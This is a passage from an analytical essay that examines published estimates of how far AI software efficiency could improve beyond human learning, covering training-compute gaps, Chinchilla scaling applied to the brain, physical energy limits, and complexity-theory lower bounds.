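Six months earlier, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) had used a larger training run. The research note assumed that GPT-6 would be as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, which gave 1e29 FLOP. That figure is an extrapolation from early 2025 and does not describe GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. With the same 1e24 FLOP for the brain, the gap was 5 OOMs if each of GPT-6's computations was as useful as a human one. Between February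 and August 2025, the central estimate of the gap fell by an OOM because the assumed training run was ten times smaller, without any new finding about brains or learning.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 100,000-fold human advantage that comes from the same calculation. According to a footnote, they divide 1e29 FLOP for a future GPT-6, which they suppose is as capable as a human, by Cotra's 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime. The figure is therefore not a finding about existing models, and it doesn't independently confirm the 5 OOMs.

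The gap is the logarithm of a ratio:

gap in OOMs = log10 (training compute of ASARA / lifetime learning compute)

Every OOM added to ASARA's training adds an OOM to the gap.

| Brain's computing rate | Lifetime learning compute | Gap if ASARA takes 1e27 FLOP | 1e28 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP | 1e30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e22 FLOP | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e24 FLOP | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
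| 1e17 FLOP/s | 1e26 FLOP | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

*Gap in OOMs. Own arithmetic.*

If ASARA could take anywhere from 1e27 to 1e30 FLOP to train, the gap could be 1 to 8 OOMs, a range almost twice as wide as the published range of 2 to 6.

Because headroom depends on how much compute ASARA's training uses, someone who thinks that current methods are poor, and that automating AI research will take 1e30 FLOP, should expect more headroom than someone who thinks 1e27 will be enough. The ceiling is the same in both cases, but an ASARA that takes more compute to train starts further below it. Pessimism about current methods is therefore a reason to expect an intelligence explosion to start later, but with more room for improvement once it does. A company that reaches ASARA mainly through better algorithms will also start closer to the ceiling than one that gets there in the same year with a bigger training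 run.

Extra headroom adds little accelerating progress at Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of returns. The change from 1e29 to 1e28 FLOP therefore matters much less to someone who accepts that median than to someone who accepts the top of their range.

The comparison with humans is about reaching the same capability with less computation, 1e24 FLOP instead of 1e28, but the model applies those 4 OOMs to gains beyond today's capability. This assumes that human-style learning would keep its 10,000-fold advantage with 1e28 FLOP, the computation of ten thousand lifetimes. No brain has ever learned on that scale, so nobody can check whether the advantage would hold.

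### Equal ability at equal running cost

Davidson and Houlden also have to assume that ASARA, once trained, does as much useful AI research per FLOP as a human expert's brain. They justify this by showing that it fits their definition of ASARA. A company whose chips perform 1e21 FLOP/s would take about four months to complete a training run of 1e28 FLOP, and could then run the equivalent of a million human experts at 1e15 FLOP/s each. If the company has 1,000 human researchers, that is 1,000 experts' worth of labour for each researcher, close to the 900-fold increase in the definition.

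The Chinchilla scaling rule, which Davidson and Houlden use elsewhere in their paper, makes this assumption more concrete. The rule is to train a language model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter (a number that training adjusts). By the usual approximation, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so 1e28 FLOP would train a network of about 9 trillion parameters. Running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so 1e15 FLOP/s would produce about 55 tokens a second (own arithmetic). The assumption is then that an AI writing or reasoning at 55 tokens a second does as much research as one human expert. This seems possible, but the estimates of brain compute are not evidence for it.

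If a system instead needed 1e17 FLOP/s to match an expert, the same chips would supply only ten experts' worth of labour per researcher, too little to meet the definition of ASARA. The system would also be less efficient than a human in operation, not only in training, so its disadvantage would exceed the 4 OOMs.

If ASARA needed less computation to run than a brain, some of its extra training might be the reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study of a simple board game in which ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much during play. At that ratio, an ASARA that matched an expert with only 1e14 FLOP/s could have done so with about seven times less training if it had used as much computation as the brain to run. The gap would then be a little over 3 OOMs. One board game is weak evidence for the ratio in AI research, but the example shows that comparing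 training computation alone can make the gap look too large or too small.

### Data and computation

The human advantage is easier to see in data than in computation. By common estimates, a child encounters about 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text.

This resembles the 100,000-fold difference in training efficiency, but the two ratios measure different things. Davidson and Houlden count human experience as one data point per second, or 1e9 over 30 years. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 1e28 FLOP would use about 1.8e14 tokens, or 180,000 times as many data points. But the brain would perform 1e15 FLOP per data point, compared with about 5.5e13 per token for the network. The brain therefore uses about 18 times as much computation on each data point, so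 its overall advantage in computation is 180,000 divided by 18, or 10,000 (own arithmetic). If a method learned from far less data but had to process each piece more thoroughly, it would save much less computation than data.

The count of human data also depends largely on convention. A second of life includes sights, sounds and touch, and the optic nerve alone has about a million fibres. If a second counted as 1,000 data points, the network would use only 180 times as much data as a person. The gap in computation would still be 4 OOMs, because it depends only on the total computation each uses.

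Language models also learn many things that an AI researcher doesn't need. They can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and history, and no individual has learned all of that from 100 million words. Some of their extra data and computation therefore goes toward covering more subjects. If developers can leave out many of those subjects when they train ASARA, they will need less data and computation than the general-purpose training run that the estimates assume, and the gap to human learning will be smaller from the start.

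## How far learning could improve beyond the human brain

Matching human learning accounts for about 4 orders of magnitude of the published headroom. The rest would come from learning more efficiently than the brain, for which no existing learner can serve as a reference point. In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a system might learn more efficiently than a person, guess a range for each, and multiply the ranges together.

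| Source of improvement | Guessed gain | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| The brain gets too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| Little of the data is relevant | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| The data could be of higher quality | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Brain algorithms have to obey physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| People vary in ability | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
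| Better learning algorithms may exist | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| People coordinate through language | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven together | | 4 to 14 |

*A factor of 3 counts as half an OOM.*

### More relevant and better-presented data

A human expert in machine learning spends at most about eight hours a day on focused study, and some of that goes to subjects that don't help with AI research, such as poetry and history. An AI system could study relevant material 24 hours a day, which gives the low end of 3. The high end of 10 corresponds to a person who has averaged just under two and a half hours of relevant study a day.

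Even a factor of 10 could be too low. Someone who has done 10,000 hours of relevant study by the age of 30 has averaged less than an hour a day, which would make the factor about 26 (own arithmetic). But much of the remaining time isn't wasted, because a researcher also needs to be able to talk, read and understand how objects behave.

The quality factor reflects how well the relevant material teaches. People learn much faster from material organised by an outstanding communicator, but most material is much worse than that. AI systems could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of work that no human could do. Davidson and Houlden estimate a gain of "at least 3X and plausibly 300X", but neither number is based on a measurement. They acknowledge that producing high-quality data may take a lot of computation. With a fixed stock of chips, this would reduce the net gain.

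### Too little data for the size of the brain

The largest of the seven factors is based on the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a fixed budget of computation between a larger network and more text. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that when the number of parameters doubles, the number of tokens should double too. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as the earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

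They summarised their results in a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.339 + 411 / D^0.285

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the network and its dataset became. The second term is the loss from having too small a network, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Training costs about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the best split of a fixed budget minimizes the sum of the second and third terms for a given N × D. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the budget because the two exponents are nearly equal.

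Davidson and Houlden apply the rule to a person by treating synapses as parameters and seconds of experience as tokens. With 1e14 synapses (roughly 1,000 per neuron, according to AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*) and 1e9 seconds of experience, a person gets one data point for every 100,000 synapses. Reaching 20 data points per synapse would take about 60 million years.

In the formula, a network with the brain's size and amount of data has a loss of 0.007 from its limited size and 1.12 from its limited data. More than 99% of the avoidable loss therefore comes from the shortage of data, and making the network much smaller would raise the loss only slightly. A network with 350 million parameters, trained on 8.3 billion tokens, would have the same loss as the brain-sized network. Training it would take 1.7e19 FLOP, 4.5 OOMs less than the 6e23 FLOP for the larger one (own arithmetic). Tamay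 Besiroglu, who wrote code to calculate the gain for Davidson and Houlden's paper, also found 4.5 OOMs. A rough estimate from a graph had been more than 5.

This is a saving at constant performance, whereas the headroom in the model refers to greater capability from the same computation. The formula gives a similar answer when computation is held constant. A network with the brain's proportions would need 4.9 OOMs more computation to match the loss that a well-proportioned network would reach with 6e23 FLOP (own arithmetic).

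Errors in fitting the formula make little difference. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates very different constants, including 2,085 instead of 411, but they give a gain of 4.7 OOMs (own arithmetic). *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovers the original data points from a published graph and finds that the exponent governing the best network size is more than forty times as uncertain as Hoffmann and colleagues reported. The exponent is still close to one half, so the finding that parameters and data should scale equally holds.

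The definition of a data point matters much more. If a second of experience counts as 10 data points and the brain's total computation stays at 6e23 FLOP, the gain is 2.7 OOMs. With 100 data points a second, it falls to 0.9, and with a little over 300, it disappears (own arithmetic). *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on the differences between brains and artificial networks, notes that an image contains about as much information as a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. One entirely new image each second would therefore remove most or all of the gain. But the essay argues against counting this way because one second of experience is usually very similar to the next. It adds that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, although they receive much less sensory data.

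It is also doubtful whether the formula describes brains. One objection in the online discussion *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* is that the connection is "bizarre", since researchers fitted the formula to language models. Training Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, took almost exactly 6e23 FLOP, the same computation as a person's brain does in 30 years. The formula implies that Chinchilla learned far more than the person. But people can do AI research and Chinchilla couldn't, so the brain must be getting more from its data than the formula allows.

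There is still good reason to think more data would help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who care about running costs train smaller models on more data, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained its small Llama 3 model on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Evolution involved different trade-offs. Doubling the length of an animal's childhood gives it more chances to die before it reproduces, whereas a larger brain mainly requires more food. Natural selection could therefore have favoured large brains with little experience, even if a smaller brain with more experience would have learned as much with less computation.

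The range of 10 to 100,000 runs from far below Besiroglu's figure to slightly above it. The low end is not especially cautious, because the result of the calculation changes easily with its assumptions.

### Changes to the learning algorithm

Brains work under physical constraints that software can avoid. Signals travel slowly between distant parts of the brain, which rules out algorithms that need those parts to communicate constantly. The transformers behind today's language models depend on using the same connection strengths in several places at once, which a brain can't do. Synapses change in response to nearby activity, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter according to its effect on the network's error. Davidson and Houlden guess that removing these constraints would improve efficiency by a factor of 3 to 100.

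Some evidence suggests that the last constraint, local learning, is a handicap. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* recounts that since 1949 researchers have been proposing learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, and that every one has performed worse than the standard method for training artificial networks, or at best about as well. But nobody knows which rule the brain uses, and it may be better than any of the proposals.

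The estimate for human variation assumes that someone could combine the best mutations found in different people and continue in the same direction, perhaps adding more than 100 IQ points. To convert this into computation, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points. A 100-point gain then takes a little over three doublings, or 10 times as much computation, which is the top of their range.

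The conversion from IQ points to computation depends heavily on how many points each doubling of computation adds. If a doubling added only 15 points, a gain of 100 points would be equivalent to about 100 times as much computation (own arithmetic). The weak relationship between brain size and intelligence makes a lower value plausible. IQ also ranks people against one another, so it isn't clear what a score 100 points above the average would mean.

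Davidson and Houlden argue that learning algorithms could improve on the brain's because evolution searches blindly and often settles for poor designs, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up again to end close to where it started. They also estimate that the brain's learning algorithm is at most about a billion bits long, because the genome has to encode it. AI could write much longer algorithms, and in the extreme case could write knowledge directly into a program instead of having the program learn it.

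They guess that all of this together allows a 3- to 30-fold improvement. There is no obvious reason why improvements that nobody has thought of yet should stop at 30. Training efficiency is also a poor measure when knowledge is written directly into a program, because whoever writes the program does the work and no training computation is needed for that knowledge.

AI systems might coordinate better than people, who have to put their thoughts into words, which is slow and loses information. AI systems might instead exchange the internal numerical representations that their networks compute with, and copies of the same system could share them directly. Davidson and Houlden expect this to make large teams more capable and guess a factor of 3 to 10. This could plausibly increase what a company gets from its AI systems, but it would not obviously make any of them learn more efficiently.

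### From seven guesses to one range

The low ends of the seven ranges add up to 4 OOMs and the high ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden consider 14 extremely high and suspect they counted some gains more than once, so they lower the high end to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and the brain gives 6 to 16 OOMs. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress, with every value in the range equally likely.

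In an earlier research note written with other co-authors, Davidson and colleagues put the limit 4 to 12 OOMs above the brain and 9 to 17 OOMs above a future GPT-6. The midpoint of the second range is 13, compared with 11 in the later model. One OOM of the difference comes from the later model's smaller gap between AI and the brain, and the other from lowering the top of the range above the brain from 12 to 10.

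Adding all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, gives the most extreme totals that the seven guesses allow. They can occur only if all the factors are small at once or large at once. Suppose instead that the factors are independent, and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. The total is then centred on the sum of the midpoints:

3 + 0.75 + 1.5 + 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.75 = 9 OOMs

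The variance of each factor is the square of its width in OOMs divided by 12. The widths are 4, 0.5, 2, 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the variances add up to 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.4 OOMs. The total would have a 90% chance of being between roughly 6.7 and 11.3 OOMs (own arithmetic). Two thirds of the variance comes from the shortage of data, so better evidence about that factor would narrow the range more than better evidence about the other six combined.

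Independence between the factors is as strong a reason to raise the bottom of the range from 4 to almost 7 as it is to lower the top from 14 to about 11. Davidson and Houlden lower only the top, which moves the centre from 9 to 7. With independent factors, the total would be below 7 only about 8% of the time.

The factors probably aren't fully independent, because several depend on how far evolution fell short of the best possible design. Someone who overestimates this shortfall will overestimate all of those factors. That would justify a range closer to the original 4 to 14, but the centre would still be 9. A centre of 7 would require the factors to overlap by about 2 OOMs, or the individual guesses to be too high.

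### Where the guesses came from

In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson said he had interviewed people about how learning could become more efficient than the brain's, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He included a factor for better learning algorithms because a reviewer had pointed out that further fundamental improvements might exist, and he didn't want to bias the estimate downward by leaving them out. He agreed that this number had especially little support.

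One reader objected that nothing in the paper justified the upper ends of its ranges. The reader asked why better algorithms could improve learning 30 times but not 300 or 3 million times, and why better data could help 300 times but not 3,000. The known limits of physics barely restrict these numbers. The reader also worried that the simulation and equations would make the forecast look better supported than it was.

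Davidson largely accepted the criticism of the range. He agreed that the real uncertainty was much larger than the simulation assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate, which indicates that little work had gone into it. The paper now states that some factors, including physical constraints and fundamental improvements, could plausibly exceed their upper estimates.

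He didn't accept that the paper contained no evidence about the limit. He argued that the interviews turned up several large improvements over the brain when they could have turned up none. Readers can also follow the reasoning behind some of the numbers, such as those for the shortage of data and human variation. These points are fair, but they mostly support the claim that learning could improve substantially beyond the brain, and do little to show how far.

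Another reader added up the high ends of the ranges and got 14 orders of magnitude, where the paper had 12. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the reduced upper limit of 10. He also ran the model with an upper limit of 16 orders of magnitude above the brain, which he considered reasonable, though he thought it was too high. In that run, the chance of compressing ten years of progress into one rose from about 15% to about 25%.

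The figure of 10 OOMs above the brain is the point at which the authors stopped finding the total believable, not a strict limit. Someone with different intuitions could choose a different figure without contradicting any of their evidence.

### Reasons for a lower figure

Some of the factors overlap. Good teaching material leaves out what the student doesn't need, so the gain from higher quality already includes some of the gain from relevance. People presumably differ in intelligence partly because their brains learn differently, so human variation overlaps with better learning algorithms. Coordination may not belong in an estimate of training efficiency.

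Removing relevance, human variation and coordination altogether would leave a range of 2.5 to 11 OOMs, centred on 6.75 (own arithmetic). That is very close to the centre of the published range, so Davidson and Houlden's adjustment is about as large as these overlaps could justify. But the low end also falls, from 4 to 2.5, because overlapping gains are counted twice in the low total too. If the shortage of data also contributed nothing, the range would be 1.5 to 6 OOMs.

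Another difficulty is that AI systems already have several of the advantages on the list, including gradient descent, parameter reuse, and the ability to train on far more data than a person encounters. Yet Davidson and Houlden expect ASARA to learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a human. If the brain has a handicap of 4.5 OOMs from too little data, and a well-proportioned ASARA doesn't share that handicap but is still 4 OOMs behind, the brain must have some other advantage worth about 8.5 OOMs. To get the full headroom, AI researchers would have to find that unknown advantage and combine it with everything artificial networks already do better.

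It may not be possible to combine the brain's learning efficiency with the gains from training on more data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that people generalise well because their brains are far too large for the data they receive. On this hypothesis, training an oversized network on a small, varied dataset, with large adjustments at each step, leads it to general solutions instead of memorised details. The essay rates this proposal "unlikely" to be correct. If it is correct, though, the brain's efficiency comes partly from its shortage of data, and a system trained on the recommended 20 data points per parameter would lose some of the advantage the estimate assumes.

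The size of the total is also a reason for caution. Davidson and Houlden point out that Epoch AI found a 2 OOM gain over three years in the efficiency of training models to GPT-2's level, and no clear examples of much larger gains over any period. The published headroom is 6 to 16 OOMs. A reader answered that transistor costs fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, so improvements on this scale do happen. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas most of these gains would have to go beyond what evolution achieved.

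The same reader pointed out that Epoch AI's figure is for the downward direction, where there should be less room for improvement. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument. He knew of no data on upward gains, but suggested collecting some by training the best model possible today with the computation used for GPT-2 or GPT-3, then estimating how much computation the methods of that time would have needed to match it.

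## What physics and computer science can prove about the limit

The estimates based on the brain depend on guesses about learning that nobody can yet check, so a proven limit would be better evidence. The best-known proven limit in computing is Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information (a single 0 or 1). It is a limit on hardware, though it often comes up in discussions of how far AI could improve. Limits on software come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps a problem requires. Nobody has proved such a limit for general intelligence.

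### The least energy a computation can use

Landauer's limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, according to which total entropy never falls. Before an erasure, a memory cell may hold either 0 or 1. Afterwards it holds 0, whatever it held before. Halving the number of possible states lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. The surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, and they gain it as heat. At temperature T, an amount of heat Q carries Q/T of entropy, so

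Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 2.9e-21 joules per bit erased, so one joule can erase at most a little over 3e20 bits. Cooling the chip doesn't lower the total energy needed, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy moving heat into the warm room as the colder chip saves.

Ordinary computers constantly erase bits because many of their basic circuits put out less information than they take in. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the circuit keeps no record of which.

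In their research note on physical limits, Davidson and colleagues express the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP) per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two numbers and outputs one, so it loses 8 bits. They add a little for intermediate steps and round the total to 10 bit erasures per FLOP, which allows at most 3e19 FLOP per joule. They estimate that today's chips perform about 1e13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

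Landauer's limit doesn't apply to a computer that erases nothing. A reversible AND gate keeps both inputs and records the result in a third bit, so it loses no information. However, the leftover bits pile up. To clear them without erasing them, a program can copy out its answer and then run all its steps backwards, which roughly doubles the number of operations. Reversible computing can therefore save energy, but it requires more operations. Davidson and colleagues allow that reversible computing could exceed their 6.5 OOMs, but they don't estimate by how much.

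### How far conventional chips could improve

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found a much closer limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in today's processors, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They multiplied the energy lost when a transistor switches by the number of transistors that switch in one operation. A transistor working at Landauer's limit would be too unreliable, so they allowed extra energy and used a range of 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules per switch. A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch each time. Control circuitry and other overheads could raise the number that switch to 3,000. Counting only switching energy, these ranges put the limit between 3.3e14 and 1.1e18 FLOP per joule.

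Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. Shrinking a chip does little to reduce this, because a centimetre of wire stores about as much charge at a given voltage as it did ten or twenty years ago. With wires and leakage included, the central estimate is 4.7e15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than current processors. Davidson and colleagues use this figure for the room left in current chip technology, and it is almost 4 OOMs below their figure for Landauer's limit (own arithmetic).

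Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates the top speed of a single chip. Its model is fitted to data on 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom. It predicts that chip speed will stop rising between 2027 and 2035, at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. The model leaves out three-dimensional chip designs and covers only current transistor technology.

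### Operations per joule and operations per task

These figures limit how many operations a chip can perform per joule or per second, but not how few operations a task needs, which depends on the software. The energy for a training run is the number of operations divided by the operations per joule, so either can improve without the other.

| Chips | Energy for 1e28 FLOP | Energy for 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
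| Today's, at 1e13 FLOP per joule | 280 GWh | 28 MWh |
| 200 times better | 1.4 GWh | 140 kWh |
| At Landauer's limit, 3e19 FLOP per joule | 93 kWh | 9 Wh |

*Own arithmetic. The columns are the assumed training run for ASARA and the central estimate for a human lifetime of learning.*

In the table, better chips move a developer down and better software moves it to the right. Landauer's limit sets the bottom row for conventional computers, but no physical law in the calculation rules out adding a column for 1e20 FLOP. A software intelligence explosion stays in the top row because its stock of chips is fixed.

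Davidson and colleagues set separate limits of about 13 OOMs for software and 6 for chip technology, which add up to 19 for an explosion in which AI improves both. They present both figures as "effective physical limits", which can mislead readers about the software figure, because it comes from the comparison with the brain and not from any physical law.

Physics doesn't limit effective compute indirectly either. At the top of the published range, the developer would perform only 1e28 FLOP to match a run of 1e44 FLOP with older software. The older-software run would take more than 5,000 years of the world's current energy use, even at Landauer's limit (own arithmetic), but the estimate doesn't require anyone to perform it.

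### The dispute over the brain's energy efficiency

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and brain-like hardware, has argued that the brain is already close to the practical limits of energy efficiency for conventional computers. He thinks this will make takeoff slower, because an AI that matches the brain will have little room left to improve its energy efficiency. If the brain were 6 OOMs short of the limit, hardware could improve by that much after AI had matched the brain, and an intelligence explosion might compress two decades of progress into a much shorter time. Cannell was arguing against a scenario he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In this scenario, an AI slightly smarter than people, running on ordinary graphics processors, rewrites its own code and becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient.

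The chip estimates partly support Cannell on energy. If the brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s on 10 to 20 watts, it gets 5e13 to 1e14 FLOP per joule. That is 50 to 100 times below the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, but 300,000 to 600,000 times below the figure for Landauer's limit (own arithmetic). Whether the brain is "near the limit" depends largely on which limit one means, and Cannell meant the practical one. He also said that 6 OOMs of improvement would require reversible computing. The arithmetic is consistent with this, because 6 OOMs would mean 5e19 to 1e20 FLOP per joule, and Landauer's limit allows only 3e19 at ten erasures per FLOP. Cannell expects reversible machines to be bulky and extremely sensitive to heat and stray radiation, and doesn't think anyone will build a useful one soon.

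One critic replied that rewriting an AI's code doesn't change the thermodynamics of its chips, and that Yudkowsky had never claimed it did. The scenario was about better algorithms, so a limit on energy efficiency was irrelevant. Cannell answered that large gains have to come from some combination of software and hardware, and that Yudkowsky himself had cited the brain's wasted energy as evidence of room for improvement. Cannell's reply is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's use of the energy figures, but it doesn't affect the case for an explosion driven by software alone.

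Cannell needed a separate argument about algorithms to rule out the software explosion as well. He reasoned that evolution produced the brain's learning methods along with its circuits, so if the circuits are close to optimal, the methods probably are too. He also pointed out that he had predicted the success of simply making neural networks larger, which he took as a sign that there was limited room for cleverer software. He acknowledged that this part of his case was less precise. A critic objected that people differ much more in thinking ability than in brain energy use, which suggests that evolution had not perfected the software. Cannell attributed the differences in ability to small variations in hardware, multiplied by different experience.

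The inference from circuits to learning methods is weak. Natural selection acts on energy use in every generation, because an animal that wastes energy needs more food, but it has never selected for skill at AI research.

Several of Cannell's critics argued that energy hardly matters, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Cannell himself estimated that an early human-level AI would use about a kilowatt, or roughly $2,000 of electricity a year. Other critics said that companies could make more chips or connect them with light instead of wires. These replies are reasons to doubt that energy will hold AI back, but they are not evidence that better algorithms exist.

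The critics' best argument about algorithms was that neurons are slow, which limits the brain to methods with few consecutive steps. One critic compared this to calculating the sine of a number. A program with only two clock cycles has to look the answer up in an enormous table, but with 200 cycles it can calculate the answer using almost no memory. Similarly, there might be a method of recognising images that uses far fewer operations in total but has to do a thousand of them one after another, which a chip could run even though evolution couldn't have found it. The brain's efficiency therefore needn't be a ceiling for software, though the argument doesn't establish that anyone will find such a method or how much it would save.

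Cannell and his critics disagreed less about software than it appeared. He expected some room for better algorithms, and he attributed AI's inefficiency relative to the brain more to its algorithms than to its chips. Even if he is right about energy, there would still be a gap of 4 orders of magnitude between AI training and human learning for software to close.

### What a proof about software looks like

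To prove a limit on software, one has to show that no program can beat it, including programs nobody has written. Computer scientists call such a result a lower bound, meaning the minimum number of steps or amount of data that any method of a specified kind needs to solve a precisely defined problem.

Sorting is the standard example. Suppose a program has to put three items in order and can only ask which of two items is larger. There are six possible orders. Two yes-or-no questions have only four possible sets of answers, so they can't distinguish all six, and in some cases the program needs a third question. In general, k comparisons have at most 2^k sets of answers, and n items have n! possible orders (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n). The program can be sure of the right order only if 2^k is at least n!, which means

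k ≥ log2(n!) ≈ n log2 n − 1.44n

Any method that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. The crudest method compares every item with every other and needs 500 billion. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 19 million. The crude method therefore leaves room for 4.4 OOMs of improvement, while merge sort is within about 2.5% of the minimum (own arithmetic). Forecasters have no comparable minimum for the computation AI needs.

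A program can get around this limit if the items are six-digit numbers. It deals them into ten piles by their last digit, gathers the piles in order, and repeats this for each digit to the left. After six rounds the numbers are sorted. This method, called radix sort, sorts a million numbers in six million moves without comparing any two of them. With 1,000 piles and three digits at a time, it needs only two million moves.

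Radix sort doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof assumed that a program learns about the items only by comparing them in pairs. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information. Putting an item in one of 1,000 piles uses almost ten bits. Any program needs about 18.5 million bits to sort a million items, but radix sort gets them in fewer steps. The limit on comparisons was correct, but it would have been a mistake to apply it to all sorting methods.

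### Recent claims about hard problems

A lower bound for matrix multiplication would be more relevant to AI, because neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a preprint on 24 November 2026 in which it claims to settle how fast matrices can be multiplied.

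The usual method multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^3 steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered it to 2.371. The best proven lower bound on the exponent was still 2, which follows from having to write down n^2 results. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a preprint claims that any method built from ordinary arithmetic needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, and that this bound, combined with an earlier algorithm, makes the exponent exactly 2.25.

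Nobody had announced an independent review of the new proof when the preprint appeared. OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but that version covers only methods that don't use division. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche* adds that an internal AI model wrote the manuscript and that OpenAI describes such manuscripts as raw research output that may contain problems.

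Even if the proof is correct, it leaves a lot of room for improvement. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes 1e12 multiplications and the claimed minimum is 5e8, a difference of 3.3 OOMs (own arithmetic). The bound doesn't count additions, and an algorithm that approaches it might be useless at practical sizes. It also wouldn't be a limit on AI, because a learning system could avoid multiplying large matrices altogether, just as radix sort avoids comparisons.

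Some well-known limits are only conjectures. One is the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. In 3-SAT, many variables must be set to "true" or "false" to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard too. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic announced on the same day in October 2026 that their models had disproved it.

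OpenAI's claimed algorithm runs faster than exponential time but slower than the "polynomial" time that theorists regard as efficient. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are examining the work with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the three have warned that their involvement does not certify the result. If the claim holds up, any ceiling based on the hypothesis was too low.

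The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, may be a similar case. The usual algorithm takes about n log n steps and has been standard for more than 60 years. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have reduced this to about n√(log n) and to have proved that no method within a certain model can do better. For a million data points, the saving would be a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constant factors (own arithmetic). The case for a software ceiling in the GATE model relies on the many standard algorithms that already match a theoretical minimum. That argument works only where somebody has proved the minimum. A long period without improvement is weaker evidence of a limit, and the Fourier transform may turn out to be an example.

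### Why general intelligence has no known lower bound

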